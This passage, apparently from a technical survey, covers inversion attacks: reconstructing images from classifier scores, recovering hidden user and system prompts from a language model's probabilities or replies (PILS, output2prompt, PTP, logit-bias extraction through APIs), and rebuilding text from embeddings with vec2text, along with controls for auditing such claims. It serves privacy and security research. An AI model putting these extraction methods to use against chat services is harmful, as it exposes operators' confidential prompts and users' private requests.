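D(x, z) = (w₁ + W₂z)ᵀΨ(x)

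where Ψ(x) is a vector of image features. The w₁ part rewards images that look real, and the W₂z part rewards images that fit the logits. The researchers trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and tested on photographs that neither the classifier nor the generator had seen in training.

The study compared two ordinary classifiers, ResNet-152 and Inception-V3, with a "robust" ResNet-152 trained to withstand small image changes designed to fool it. Four people each looked at 64 originals and chose the closer of two reconstructions. They preferred reconstructions from the robust ResNet to those from the ordinary one 76.5% of the time, and the new generator's to the 2016 method's 87.5% of the time. They chose ResNet's over Inception's only 52.7% of the time, a difference that could be chance with 256 judgements. The 2016 method did slightly better than the new one on LPIPS, an automatic measure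 of visual similarity, probably because it is trained on a very similar measure.

Earlier work inverted classifiers by searching for an image and found this easier with robust classifiers, possibly only because their gradients guide the search better. Teterwak and colleagues' generator doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so the difference must lie in the logits. They conclude that robust classifiers' logits contain more detail, but the detail may just be easier to decode.

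Redrawing ε while keeping the logits fixed shows roughly which properties of the image the logits don't determine. Pose, size, position and left-right orientation changed, but the generator did not flip images upside down. The reconstructions varied more for the ordinary classifier.

Reconstructions of misclassified photographs were about as faithful as those of correctly classified ones, so a wrong label doesn't protect the input. The researchers also fed the reconstructions back into the classifier. The robust model gave the reconstruction the same label as the original 54% of the time if it had classified the original correctly, and 35% if it hadn't. For the ordinary ResNet, the figures were 49.3% and 29.9%. A reconstruction can therefore look convincing and still get a different label from the original, even though the scores used to build it included the original label.

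The generator also rebuilt handwritten digits and pictures of clothing from the robust classifier's logits, although both networks were trained only on ImageNet. It did much worse with the ordinary classifier's logits. When the researchers rotated ImageNet photographs by 90 degrees, the generator still reproduced textures but badly distorted animals, presumably because animals in ImageNet are nearly always upright.

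Softmax cancels any constant added to every logit, so training gives the classifier no reason to encode information in that constant. But in the robust model, shifting every logit by up to 0.3 in either direction changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. When the researchers brightened the photographs, the best-fitting common shift in the logits grew with the brightness. A service that returns probabilities instead of logits does not reveal this shift. Multiplying the robust model's logits by anything from about 0.5 to 2 also changed mainly contrast and sharpness, which suggests that the relative sizes of the logits encode the image's content. In the ordinary model, scaling also changed the content slightly, such as the shape of a coral reef.

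### Why the scores for wrong classes carry detail

A classifier computes every logit from the same final hidden state, so the logit for "lemon" carries information about a photograph even when the photograph shows a dog. Training does little to remove this information. With the usual loss, −log of the correct class's probability, the gradient on a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability, so once the probability is tiny, there is almost no gradient to change the logit. Two wrong classes with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001 look equally irrelevant to a user, but their logits differ by ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

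To test which scores hold the detail, Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a red apple green and blue. Their decoder recovered the colour precisely from all 1,000 scores. It did nearly as well when they set the five largest scores to zero, and much worse when they kept only those five. They concluded that most of the information is in the small scores. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because they trained the decoder on complete score vectors and then gave it incomplete ones. A fair test of a service that returns only the top five scores would train a new decoder on top-five outputs.

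The number of possible outputs limits how much information an output can carry about the image. With 1,000 classes, a single label carries at most 9.97 bits, and an ordered list of five classes carries at most 49.8. Adding the five probabilities to two decimal places brings the total to at most about 83 bits.

How much rounding removes depends on which numbers the service rounds. If a classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.997, the other 999 classes share 0.003, so rounding to two decimal places turns them all into zero and leaves little more than the label. Rounding the logits to whole numbers would keep most of the differences between those classes. Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every non-zero value in the two layers just before the scores with the same constant, and the reconstructions hardly changed. Setting a random half of the values to zero degraded the reconstructions more.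 *Readout Representation* (2025) recovered faithful images from heavily perturbed features in the early and middle layers of VGG19, another image classifier. These results concern hidden states, which hold more detail than scores.

None of these classifiers' developers set out to leak anything, unlike someone who trains a model to code a sensitive attribute into its scores.

### Newer decoders, image embeddings and faces

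Recent decoders often use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, built a special classifier g that makes it possible to correct the image at each step so that its scores move towards the target y:

g(x′) = (1 − λ)g(x) + λy

The diffusion model fills in whatever the scores don't determine. The method produces realistic 256 × 256 images from 1,000 ImageNet logits, or from 40 scores for facial attributes such as glasses and hats. But the researchers describe each result as a sample from the many images that fit the scores, and they don't expect it to match the original's pixels. The images are sharper than Dosovitskiy and Brox's blurry reconstructions, but they are weaker evidence that the scores leak information about the input.

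A classifier's internal features contain more information about the input image than its scores do. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports a structural similarity of 41.7 out of 100 between ImageNet photographs and reconstructions from a ResNet-50's deepest features. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method scored 7.5 on the same features.

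Image embeddings are open to similar attacks. CLIP, a widely used encoder trained to match images with their captions, computes a vector for each patch of an image. *TrustCLIP* (2026) describes an attack that translates these vectors into the format a diffusion model normally uses for text prompts, so the model can rebuild rich detail without retraining. But results vary with the decoder. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues gave another diffusion system the true CLIP features of a set of photographs, and it returned images that had the right subject but differed visibly from the originals.

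*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) reports that the latest generators turn embeddings into photorealistic faces that reliably pass face verification, and that part of an embedding can be enough. This is a serious security problem, but the embedding is meant to identify the person, so a reconstruction that passes verification may have recovered only task information. To show residual information, it would also have to reproduce details of the particular photograph, such as the expression, lighting or background.

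### Detail that the scores never held

A decoder learns what photographs usually look like and uses this to fill in missing details. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this when they inverted image features computed from greyscale pictures. The features contained no colour, but the decoder often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly. A green lawn in a reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the model's output contained information about the lawn's colour.

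Brain decoding provides the clearest demonstrations that a reconstruction can look convincing even when the data contain no information about the original image. Researchers in this field translate brain scans into image features and pass these to a generator. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the scan data so that it no longer carried any information about the pictures people had seen. They then followed a published procedure, generating five images per picture and keeping the one most similar to the true picture, and the results still looked convincing. An auditor also has the originals and can easily make the same mistake of using them to choose the reconstructions.

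*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) describes how the output drifts towards the generator's typical image for the inferred class as the signal weakens. In *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a brain-decoding method forced to compress about 14,000 measurements into 50 numbers kept between 75% and 100% of its original performance, depending on the metric.

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) use a likelihood ratio to explain why a realistic reconstruction can be weak evidence that the output held the detail it shows. The ratio is the probability of a convincing result if the output held the detail, divided by its probability if it didn't. If genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and spurious ones 90% of the time, the ratio is about 1.06, so realism is almost worthless as evidence. If the test is instead to match the reconstruction to the true image among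 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, giving a ratio of 90.

### Controls for an image inversion test

The most direct control is a generator of the same design that receives only the label. Comparing reconstructions from the scores with those from the correct label shows how much the scores reveal beyond what the task asks for, and using the predicted label instead shows how much more they reveal than a service that returns only labels. This control would have suited Teterwak and colleagues' experiment well because BigGAN takes labels by default, but their published comparisons are with other decoders and classifiers.

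Shuffling scores takes less work because it needs no second generator. The auditor swaps the scores of photographs within a class and rebuilds the images. If the images rebuilt from swapped scores are as close to the originals as those rebuilt from the correct scores, the decoder has used only the class. Shuffling across classes is a weaker control, since any decoder that gets the class right will do better with the correct scores. The auditor should decide in advance how many images to generate per input, then evaluate all of them or one chosen at random.

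An identification test turns the result into bits. Suppose the auditor has 50 equally likely photographs of one class, and a similarity measure matches the reconstruction to the right one 60% of the time. Fano's inequality gives at least

log₂ 50 − H_b(0.4) − 0.4 × log₂ 49 ≈ 5.64 − 0.97 − 2.25 ≈ 2.4 bits

Every candidate has the same correct label, so all of this information goes beyond that label. Candidates from different classes would make the test too easy. In one of Shirakawa and colleagues' tests, a decoder beat chance at choosing between two candidates even though it often failed to place images in the right category.

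As with text, the similarity measure used to evaluate a reconstruction must not be the one the attack was built to maximise. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe images that were built from CLIP features and succeeded in about 75% of two-way comparisons scored with CLIP, although their pixels matched the originals barely better than chance.

Identity matching for faces has the same weakness. The standard check for typical-member attacks is whether a second classifier, trained on the same people, recognises the reconstructed face. Ho and colleagues tested one attack whose reconstructions passed this check 91.39% of the time. When they showed each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, beside four real photographs of the person, Gemini accepted only 28.37%. On real photographs, it accepted 93.84% of matching pairs and 4.41% of mismatched ones. The attack had found patterns that trigger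 face classifiers without looking like the person. The second classifier accepted 89.04% of the reconstructions that didn't resemble the target, but only 0.94% of ordinary photographs of strangers given random names.

Even an independent classifier may not be enough to judge reconstructions, so people should also look at a sample of them. Ehrlich and colleagues tested a rival diffusion method whose faces matched 92.2% of the target attributes according to the classifier that guided it, but 73.0% according to an unrelated one. On ImageNet, the rival method scored higher than their own under an independent classifier, yet many of its images didn't depict the target class at all.

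A poor reconstruction also needs a control, because the decoder may be the cause. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their decoder together with an encoder that could keep whatever helped reconstruction. The error from the higher layers was much lower, which showed that the decoder could do better when the features held more detail. An auditor can also train separate decoders on the top 1, 5, 50 and 1,000 scores. If quality doesn't improve beyond the top score, either the remaining scores add little or the decoder can't use them. Training the decoder together with an encoder helps to tell which.

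## Recovering a hidden prompt from a language model's probabilities or replies

Users of a chat service may want to know its system prompt, and readers of a published reply may want to know the prompt that produced it. Słowikowski and Majewski, among others, have shown that an attacker who has the hidden states at every position can rebuild a short prompt almost perfectly. The attacks in this section use only the next-token probabilities that the model produces after the prompt, or just the text of its reply.

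### Training an inverter on a single distribution

In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues tested how far into a text a single word still affects next-token probabilities. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word near the start of each with a synonym, and compared Llama 2 7B's next-token probabilities with and without the swap at increasing distances from it. KL divergence, a measure of difference that gives most weight to likely tokens, can fall to zero as the distance grows. But when they stored each probability in 16 bits and counted the bits that differed, they still found differences. Even where the swap no longer affected what the model was likely to write next, it changed the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

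Their inverter is T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters that takes one sequence as input and generates another. T5 processes sequences of word vectors, so they take the logarithms of Llama 2's 32,000 probabilities and split the list into 42 pieces of up to 768 numbers. A small network converts each piece into a vector that T5 can process like a word vector, and T5 then generates a predicted prompt. They trained the inverter on Instructions-2M, a collection of 2.33 million prompts, and held out a random 1% for testing.

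The inverter recovered 26.6% of the held-out prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B and 23.4% from the chat version, with token F1 scores of 78 and 76. An inverter trained on single replies instead of probabilities recovered none exactly. In theory, the probability distribution almost surely determines the prompt, so most of the failures probably come from the inverter. A smaller version of the experiment supports this, since increasing the inverter from 60 million to 738 million parameters raised its BLEU score from 38.5 to 47.8, while the size of the model under attack made almost no difference.

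The unlikely tokens matter a great deal for recovering the prompt. Morris and colleagues trained a separate inverter for each number of top tokens, a fairer version of the test that Dosovitskiy and Brox ran on image scores. The top 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average, but an inverter given only those scored a BLEU of 21.4, compared with 38.5 for the full distribution. With the top ten tokens, the score was 4.6, no better than with the top one.

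Inversion recovered names much less well than topics. In prompts with planted personal details, the inverter for Llama 2 7B recovered 87% of countries in one set and 76% in another, but only about 1% of surnames. It often replaced a detail it failed to recover with a plausible one. For example, it turned a question about whether John Steinbeck won a Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* into one about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize, with the correct publication year for Salinger's book.

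### Why a few thousand probabilities are enough

A few thousand well-chosen logits are enough to determine the final hidden state, so the full distribution is highly redundant. Log-probabilities work too. Let h be that state, a vector of D numbers, and let w_i be the row of the output matrix that belongs to token i. The log-probability of token i is its logit, w_i·h, minus a constant, log S, that is the same for every token:

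log p_i = w_i·h − log S

Subtracting the same expression for another token j removes S:

log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j)·h

The logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is therefore a linear function of the hidden state h. An attacker who compares D tokens with one reference token gets D linear equations for the D unknown numbers in h. The equations have a single solution if the D differences w_i − w_j are linearly independent.

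Here is a model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, h = (2, −1):

| Token | Row of the output matrix | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 |
| dog | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 |
| fox | (1, 1) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 |
| owl | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 |

Suppose the attacker sees only the last column and knows the rows. With "owl" as the reference, the log-ratio for "cat" is ln(0.644/0.087) ≈ 2.00. The row for "cat" minus the row for "owl" is (1, 0), so this log-ratio is the first number in the state. Similarly, the second number is ln(0.032/0.087) ≈ −1.00. The probability of "fox" adds no information, because its log-ratio must be 2 + (−1) = 1.

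An attacker who doesn't know the rows can still use the log-ratios. From "dog", "fox" and "owl" alone, the attacker would get −1 and 1, which are the second number in the state and the sum of both numbers, so they are the same state in scrambled form. The scrambling is the same for every prompt, so an inverter trained on scrambled states can learn to recover prompts from them.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues built their attack on this in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025). They keep the log-ratios of D + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because a selection of exactly D may include some whose rows are nearly linearly dependent. For Llama 2 7B, where D is 4,096, this reduces 32,000 probabilities to about 4,200 numbers. From a single distribution, their inverter recovered 24.3% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 23.4% for the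 best version of the earlier inverter, so the compression does not seem to reduce accuracy.

### Using several steps of the reply

Compressing the probabilities makes it practical to use more of the reply. In PILS ("prompt inversion from logprob sequences"), a method by Nazir and colleagues, the model generates a reply by always choosing the most likely token, and the attacker compresses the probability distribution at each step into one vector. T5 then generates the prompt from the sequence of vectors. Storing the vectors for sixteen steps for each of two million training prompts took over 500 gigabytes, and the uncompressed probabilities would have taken nearly eight times as much.

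Later steps help because a model may not address part of the prompt until well into its reply. In one example, the inverter predicted with high confidence that the prompt contained "afraid" once the model had written "fear". At later steps, the inverter could also recover other words without any such hint in the text.

The table gives the share of prompts recovered exactly. The code and Anthropic prompts come from outside the inverter's training collection. The Anthropic set, HH, contains conversation openers, many of them toxic, that the company gathered for research on helpful and harmless assistants. The last column shows the best result from a pool of requests that ask the model to repeat its prompt.

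| Model under attack | Test prompts | PILS | Best earlier inverter | Asking for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Instructions-2M | 51.1% | 23.4% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Code | 60.5% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Anthropic HH | 13.0% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 (base) | Instructions-2M | 51.2% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 (base) | Code | 48.1% | 10.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama 2 (base) | Anthropic HH | 35.4% | 6.3% | 64.5% |
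| Llama 3 Instruct | Instructions-2M | 32.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Code | 21.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Anthropic HH | 5.1% | not tested | not tested |

The Llama 2 Chat figures use 64 steps of the reply and the others use 32.

PILS clearly beats earlier inverters, but the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the probabilities. The model always outputs the most likely token, so each hidden state also determines that token, and the inverter in effect gets the text of the reply as well as the scores behind it. PILS also trained on about two million prompts, while the strongest text-only method in the comparison trained on 30,000. Training a text-only inverter on the same prompts and replies as PILS would show how much the log-probabilities add.

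PILS also transfers poorly between models. When Nazir and colleagues applied an inverter trained on Llama 2 7B Chat to Mistral 7B Instruct, token F1 on Instructions-2M prompts was 38, compared with 61 for the text-only method. They suggest that the inverter learns quirks specific to its target model.

### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Nazir and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's more robust post-training explains why its prompts are harder to recover. This is plausible, since a base model often copies its prompt word for word, while a chat model learns to paraphrase it or refuse. Even very different harmful requests can get nearly the same refusal.

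Results for the two versions of Llama 2 are more mixed. With equal numbers of steps, an inverter recovered 35.4% of the Anthropic prompts from the base model and only 9.9% from the chat model. For code prompts, it recovered more from the chat model (56.7%) than from the base model (48.1%). Chat models tend to begin by restating the task. When a prompt asked for a Python script to average the numbers in an array, the first words of Llama 2 Chat's reply described the script in almost the same words as the prompt. Extending the replies from 16 tokens to 32 raised exact recovery on code from 23.4% to 56.7%, probably because the longer replies had room for the whole restatement.

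The replies a model learns to give therefore seem to matter more than whether it has had post-training. The evidence on Llama 3 is also thin, because its inverter trained for 50 passes over the data rather than 100, and there is no direct comparison with Llama 3's own base model.

Hidden system prompts were much harder to recover than users' prompts. On two collections of system prompts, PILS had BLEU scores of only 7.7 and 10.8 against Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues again attribute this to post-training, which discourages models from revealing system messages. But the inverter was trained mainly on short instructions, and it worked only from the reply to one question, "Who are you?" Fine-tuning it on 50 system prompts raised the score of 10.8 to 16.4, so the difficulty came at least partly from unfamiliar material. These results are weak evidence that system prompts are safe from recovery.

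### Getting probabilities from a restricted interface

Few commercial services return a full distribution, but some have offered features that reveal it indirectly. These include a list of log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, and logit bias, which lets customers raise or lower the logit of a token they choose. A large bias lifts an unlikely token into the list, and subtracting the bias then gives the original gap between that token's logit and the top token's. If the service returns only text but always picks the most likely token, the gap equals the smallest bias that makes the service pick the chosen token, which an attacker can find by binary search.

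*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimates how many API calls it takes to recover one full probability distribution from a service like GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. If the service lists the top five log-probabilities, it takes 20,000 calls, or 25,000 with a variant that avoids rounding errors. If the service returns only text, the estimate is 800,000 calls, or eight per token. But narrowing a range from 100 to one millionth by repeated halving takes about 27 calls per token (log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 27), so 2.7 million calls is more realistic at that precision.

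The linear structure greatly reduces the number of calls needed. Finlayson and colleagues collected outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo until new ones stopped adding independent directions, and concluded that its hidden state has about 4,096 numbers. An attacker who has stored that many independent outputs can work out any further distribution from about 800 calls. PILS doesn't need the stored outputs, since its inverter reads the compressed values directly. Nazir and colleagues estimate that it would need about 4,600 values per step for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 100,277 for the whole vocabulary, so 21 steps would take fewer values than one full distribution. At five values per call, each step would take 920 calls, and the 64 steps used for the best Llama 2 Chat results would take about 59,000 calls for a single prompt.

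These estimates are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* gives 23 October 2026 as the announced shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it states that supported parameters differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. OpenAI still lists log-probabilities as an optional output of its newer Responses interface, but not for every model. According to an error message quoted in a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support them. According to a reply in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, this has been true since o1-preview.

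Models that can switch their reasoning off are an exception. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting log-probabilities from both models with reasoning effort set to "none", though not when also requiring the reply to follow a fixed data format. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort settings from "low" to "max", with no "none", and GPT-6.1 Sol has the same settings. Astra and Sol therefore probably don't return log-probabilities, but GPT-6.1 Terra, which has a "none" setting, may.

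A short list of top tokens is also much less useful than the full distribution, as the top-ten experiment shows. Nazir and colleagues point out that a service can block their attack by removing logit bias, and that some services have. The attack is now most relevant to people who run a downloadable model and choose which scores to give customers or write to log files.

### Recovering a prompt from replies alone

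Many replies to the same prompt show what the model tends to say, whereas a single reply gives only one draw from each distribution. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) use this in output2prompt, the method described in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*. They sample 64 replies to each prompt, at a high temperature so that the replies differ, and cut each one off after 32 or 64 tokens. A T5 model encodes each reply separately, which keeps memory use proportional to the number of replies, and then generates the prompt from all the encodings. Training took four hours on one graphics card.

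From replies by Llama 2 7B, output2prompt exactly recovered 41.0% of held-out Instructions-2M prompts, compared with 21.1% for the chat version. The base model's result is well above the 26.6% that Morris and colleagues got from the probabilities of a single step. Using 256 replies instead of 64 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7. Lowering the temperature to 1 reduced BLEU to 45.0, presumably because the replies repeated one another more.

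The method did much worse on other kinds of prompts. On ShareGPT, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Unnatural Instructions, a set of machine-written tasks, exact recovery was close to zero and BLEU was 2.5 and 4.4, respectively. The cosine similarity between the true and recovered prompts was still above 83 out of 100 on both, so a score of 83 in this test evidently indicates little more than a similar topic.

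An attacker can collect replies that depend on a hidden system prompt by sending the model ordinary queries. Zhang and colleagues used four harmless ones, such as a request for 16 sentences in which the assistant describes itself. They trained the inverter on 25,000 system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real apps. Token F1 was 73.8 on 1,000 more prompts made the same way and 37.6 on 29 system prompts from real apps. GPT-3.5 had written all the artificial prompts to a single template, so any two of them would share many words. The token F1 between each true prompt and a reconstruction of a different one would be a useful baseline for this overlap.

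The inverter also wrote about 200 tokens regardless of the original prompt's length. When the true prompts averaged 433 tokens, the reconstructions averaged 204, and BLEU fell from 36.7 to 14.0. Cosine similarity fell only slightly, from 97.8 to 97.4, even though the reconstructions were too short to contain more than half of the text.

Some parts of a prompt may never affect the replies an attacker collects. Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that tells the model to act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and then as a technology forecaster. Without the keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historian instruction. Ordinary replies might still carry faint statistical traces of the forecaster instruction, like the secrets researchers have found in unrelated replies, but an inverter trained to write plausible prompts isn't designed to find them.

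### Writing the prompt backwards

The method in *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one reply per prompt. PTP stands for previous-token prediction, which means training a language model to predict each token from the ones after it, instead of from the ones before it as usual. Given a reply, the model predicts the prompt one token at a time, from last to first.

To train the inverter, they start the target model, Qwen3-0.6B, on each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary and let it write 256 tokens. They reverse every sequence and train a new model of the same design on the reversed text, starting from random weights. One pass takes about 38 million generated tokens, or roughly an hour on an A100 graphics card. They then fine-tune the new model on 400 ShareGPT prompts joined to the target's replies. To attack a new reply, they reverse its tokens, let the inverter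 continue, and reverse what it writes. The attacker sees only text but needs the target's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, to recover a prompt token for token.

The paper reports 64.77% exact match on 100 ShareGPT prompts to the chat version of Qwen, but this can't be the share of prompts recovered in full. With 100 prompts, that share would be a whole number. It also couldn't exceed the average token F1, reported as 63.64, because every perfect recovery scores 100 and the rest score at least zero. Both figures may count tokens that match at the same position. The BLEU of 63 is easier to interpret, and the paper's histograms show many near-perfect reconstructions and a smaller group of poor ones. The method does recover prompts, but its 64.77% shouldn't be compared with the 51% for PILS.

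Its advantage over output2prompt also depends on the measure. On the same 100 prompts, the best version of output2prompt had a much lower BLEU (41 compared with 63) but slightly higher cosine similarity and ROUGE-L, which rewards words recovered in the right order even with gaps between them. When Suhail and colleagues used a Qwen-based inverter on replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, BLEU was only 17.

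Suhail and colleagues argue that the inverter learns inversion from the generated text and that fine-tuning mainly cleans up the format. The inverter did fail when it wasn't trained on the generated text, so that stage is necessary. But when they fine-tuned on 30,000 Instructions-2M prompts instead of 400 from ShareGPT, BLEU on the ShareGPT test fell from 63 to 26. So the inverter also seems to learn from fine-tuning what typical prompts in the test collection look like.

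One study found the chat version of Qwen easier to invert than the base version, with BLEU scores of 63 and 41. The PILS study found the opposite for Llama 2 on two of its three test sets. The models, prompts and methods all differ, so neither study establishes whether post-training protects prompts in general.

### The true prompt, or one that works as well

Many prompts can produce the same reply, so Suhail and colleagues count an inverter as successful if it finds a prompt that makes the model give a reply close enough to the observed one. To test this, they put each reconstructed prompt back into the model and compared the new reply with the original. On Qwen's chat version, the new replies scored a BLEU of 65 against the originals, compared with 34 for the best version of output2prompt.

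Such a substitute is good enough for an attacker copying a commercial chatbot, who only needs instructions that produce the same behaviour, but not for one trying to find out what a particular person asked. In one of the paper's examples, the user asked whether it is appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors. The inverter returned a muddled question about reducing difficulty in the market and "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". The researchers judge the resulting reply to be consistent with the original, but the reconstructed prompt no longer mentions coordinating prices, the one detail that might interest a regulator.

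Sampling several reconstructions doesn't solve this. In another example, Suhail and colleagues sampled seven candidate prompts for one reply, and one matched the original word for word. All seven were about pricing strategies, so an attacker without the original could be nearly certain of the topic but couldn't tell which wording was correct.

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the true and reconstructed prompts were likely to produce similar outputs, which takes less computation than running both prompts. The answer was yes for 82.9% of the Instructions-2M prompts and 43.8% of the ShareGPT prompts. After fine-tuning on ShareGPT, the ShareGPT figure fell to 39.5%, even though BLEU, token F1 and cosine similarity all rose. They call the measure noisy. Running both prompts and comparing the replies is more reliable, provided the auditor also compares two replies to the true prompt, since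 sampling alone makes replies differ.

A useful reply also has to reveal something about the request. If a user asks for the capital of Uzbekistan and the model answers Tashkent, a reader can infer most of the question from the answer. This is task information. The names Morris and colleagues planted in prompts are closer to residual information. One prompt asked how much three loaves of bread would cost a buyer called Qahtani, whose name doesn't affect the total. The inverter wrote a question about Sally buying candy and chips.

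### What can make the results look better than they are

Inversion looks easy when a model repeats its prompt. For Llama 2's base version, the best request to repeat the prompt beat PILS on both the code prompts and the Anthropic prompts. Morris and colleagues chose that request after seeing the test results, and the average request recovered only 12.7% and 14.2%. However, an attacker can also try several requests. An auditor should therefore report how often asking for the prompt works, and should score the text of the reply as if it were a reconstruction. It also helps to report separate results for prompts whose distinctive words don't appear in the reply.

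Short, formulaic test prompts have a similar effect. Average prompt length ranges from 7 to 32 words across the collections that make up Instructions-2M, and many prompts are standard exercises that end with a list of options such as "yes" and "no". An inverter that identifies the exercise can fill in much of the wording from what it learned in training. About 78% of the prompts come from one collection, LaMini, so an inverter can do well overall by learning that collection's style. On the Anthropic prompts, Morris and colleagues' inverter produced an average of 39.5 tokens, while the true prompts averaged 17.9.

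The training and test prompts may also overlap. A random 1% of a large collection will contain prompts that closely resemble some in the other 99%, such as the same exercise with a different sentence in it, and there may even be exact copies. Morris and colleagues list the same number of prompts (77,840) and the same average length for two of their ten collections, Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions. This could be an error in the table, but the total of 2.33 million prompts counts both. If the same file was included twice, about 6.7% of the test prompts come from it, and nearly all of those have an exact copy in the training data.

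The same problem can distort comparisons between methods. Nazir and colleagues report a BLEU of 80.5 for PILS on prompts from Alpaca, another instruction collection, compared with 22.6 for an earlier text-based method called DORY. They acknowledge that PILS's training data includes Alpaca. The test prompts were held out, but PILS had trained on thousands of others from the same collection. Leaving whole collections out of training gives a fairer test, as does removing any test prompt that closely matches a training prompt.

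A planted detail avoids most of these problems. The auditor puts one of 100 surnames, drawn at random, into prompts where the name doesn't affect the answer, and checks that the model doesn't repeat it. Instead of waiting for the inverter to write the name, the auditor asks it for the probability of the prompt with each of the 100 names and takes the highest. Chance is 1%. If the right name wins 30% of the time, Fano's inequality gives at least

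log₂ 100 − H_b(0.7) − 0.7 × log₂ 99 ≈ 6.64 − 0.88 − 4.64 ≈ 1.1 bits

about a name that the task didn't need. An inverter can't earn this score by recognising the exercise or by remembering a training prompt, because the auditor drew the name afterwards.

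## Recovering text from its embedding

An attacker who steals an embedding has one vector for the whole text, with no reply to read and no separate state for each word. Morris and colleagues treat the inversion of such a vector as a search. Let e be the stolen embedding and φ the encoder, which the attacker can query with other texts. The attacker looks for the text whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as e:

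x̂ = argmax_x cos(φ(x), e)

Ordinary texts rarely share an embedding, so an attacker who finds a text whose embedding has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the target embedding can be fairly sure the text is the original.

Trying every text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴⁴ texts of 32 tokens. SIPIT avoids this problem for hidden states by confirming one token at a time, but an encoder combines all the tokens into a single vector, so the attacker needs a way to improve a wrong guess.

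### Bags of words and loose paraphrases

Song and Raghunathan tried to recover only the words of a short text, not their order. If the attacker has the encoder's weights, their method represents each unknown word as an adjustable mixture of every word in the vocabulary, then tunes the mixtures by gradient descent until they produce a matching embedding. This search can easily fail on a deep encoder, so the attacker first uses the embedding to estimate the output of an earlier layer, which stays closer to the words. If the attacker can only query the encoder, they train a network to predict which words the text contains. These attacks recovered between 50% and 70% of the words.

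Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, reran the query-only attacks and found that they mostly returned words that carry little information, like "the" and "to", and recovered less than 3% of named entities, such as people and places. The paper's own attack trains GPT-2 to write out the whole sentence, with the embedding in place of the first word's vector. It recovered 28% to 56% of named entities in casual conversations, depending on the encoder, and 15% to 18% in sentences from Wikipedia.

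The decoder usually wrote paraphrases of the input. For a question about the population of Fresno in 2010, seven of ten reconstructions left out the city's name. Longer texts were harder to recover. When Morris and colleagues tried this kind of decoder on 32-token Wikipedia passages, it had a BLEU of 1.0 and a token F1 of 47, slightly below the F1 of 51 for a bag-of-words attack.

### How vec2text corrects a guess

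Vec2text uses two models, both built on T5-base. An inverter writes a first guess from the embedding alone, and a corrector then improves it. For each correction, the attacker embeds the current guess to get a vector ê. The corrector receives the target embedding e, the vector ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess. Small networks turn each of the three vectors into 16 vectors that T5 can process like words, so a 32-token guess produces an input of 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 positions. The corrector then writes a new version of the whole text.

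The difference e − ê gives the corrector the direction of the guess's error. For example, if the guess has the right topic but the wrong country, the difference should mainly reflect the country.

The corrector is trained only on first guesses paired with the true texts, so it learns to make a single correction. It still works when applied 50 times in a row, probably because the first guesses in training range from poor to nearly perfect.

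The biography of Nabo Gass, the glass artist from the earlier example, took four rounds in all, counting the first guess:

| Round | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
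| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The first guess already had the painter's full name. The last round only added the comma after "August", which shows that the embedding held even that detail.

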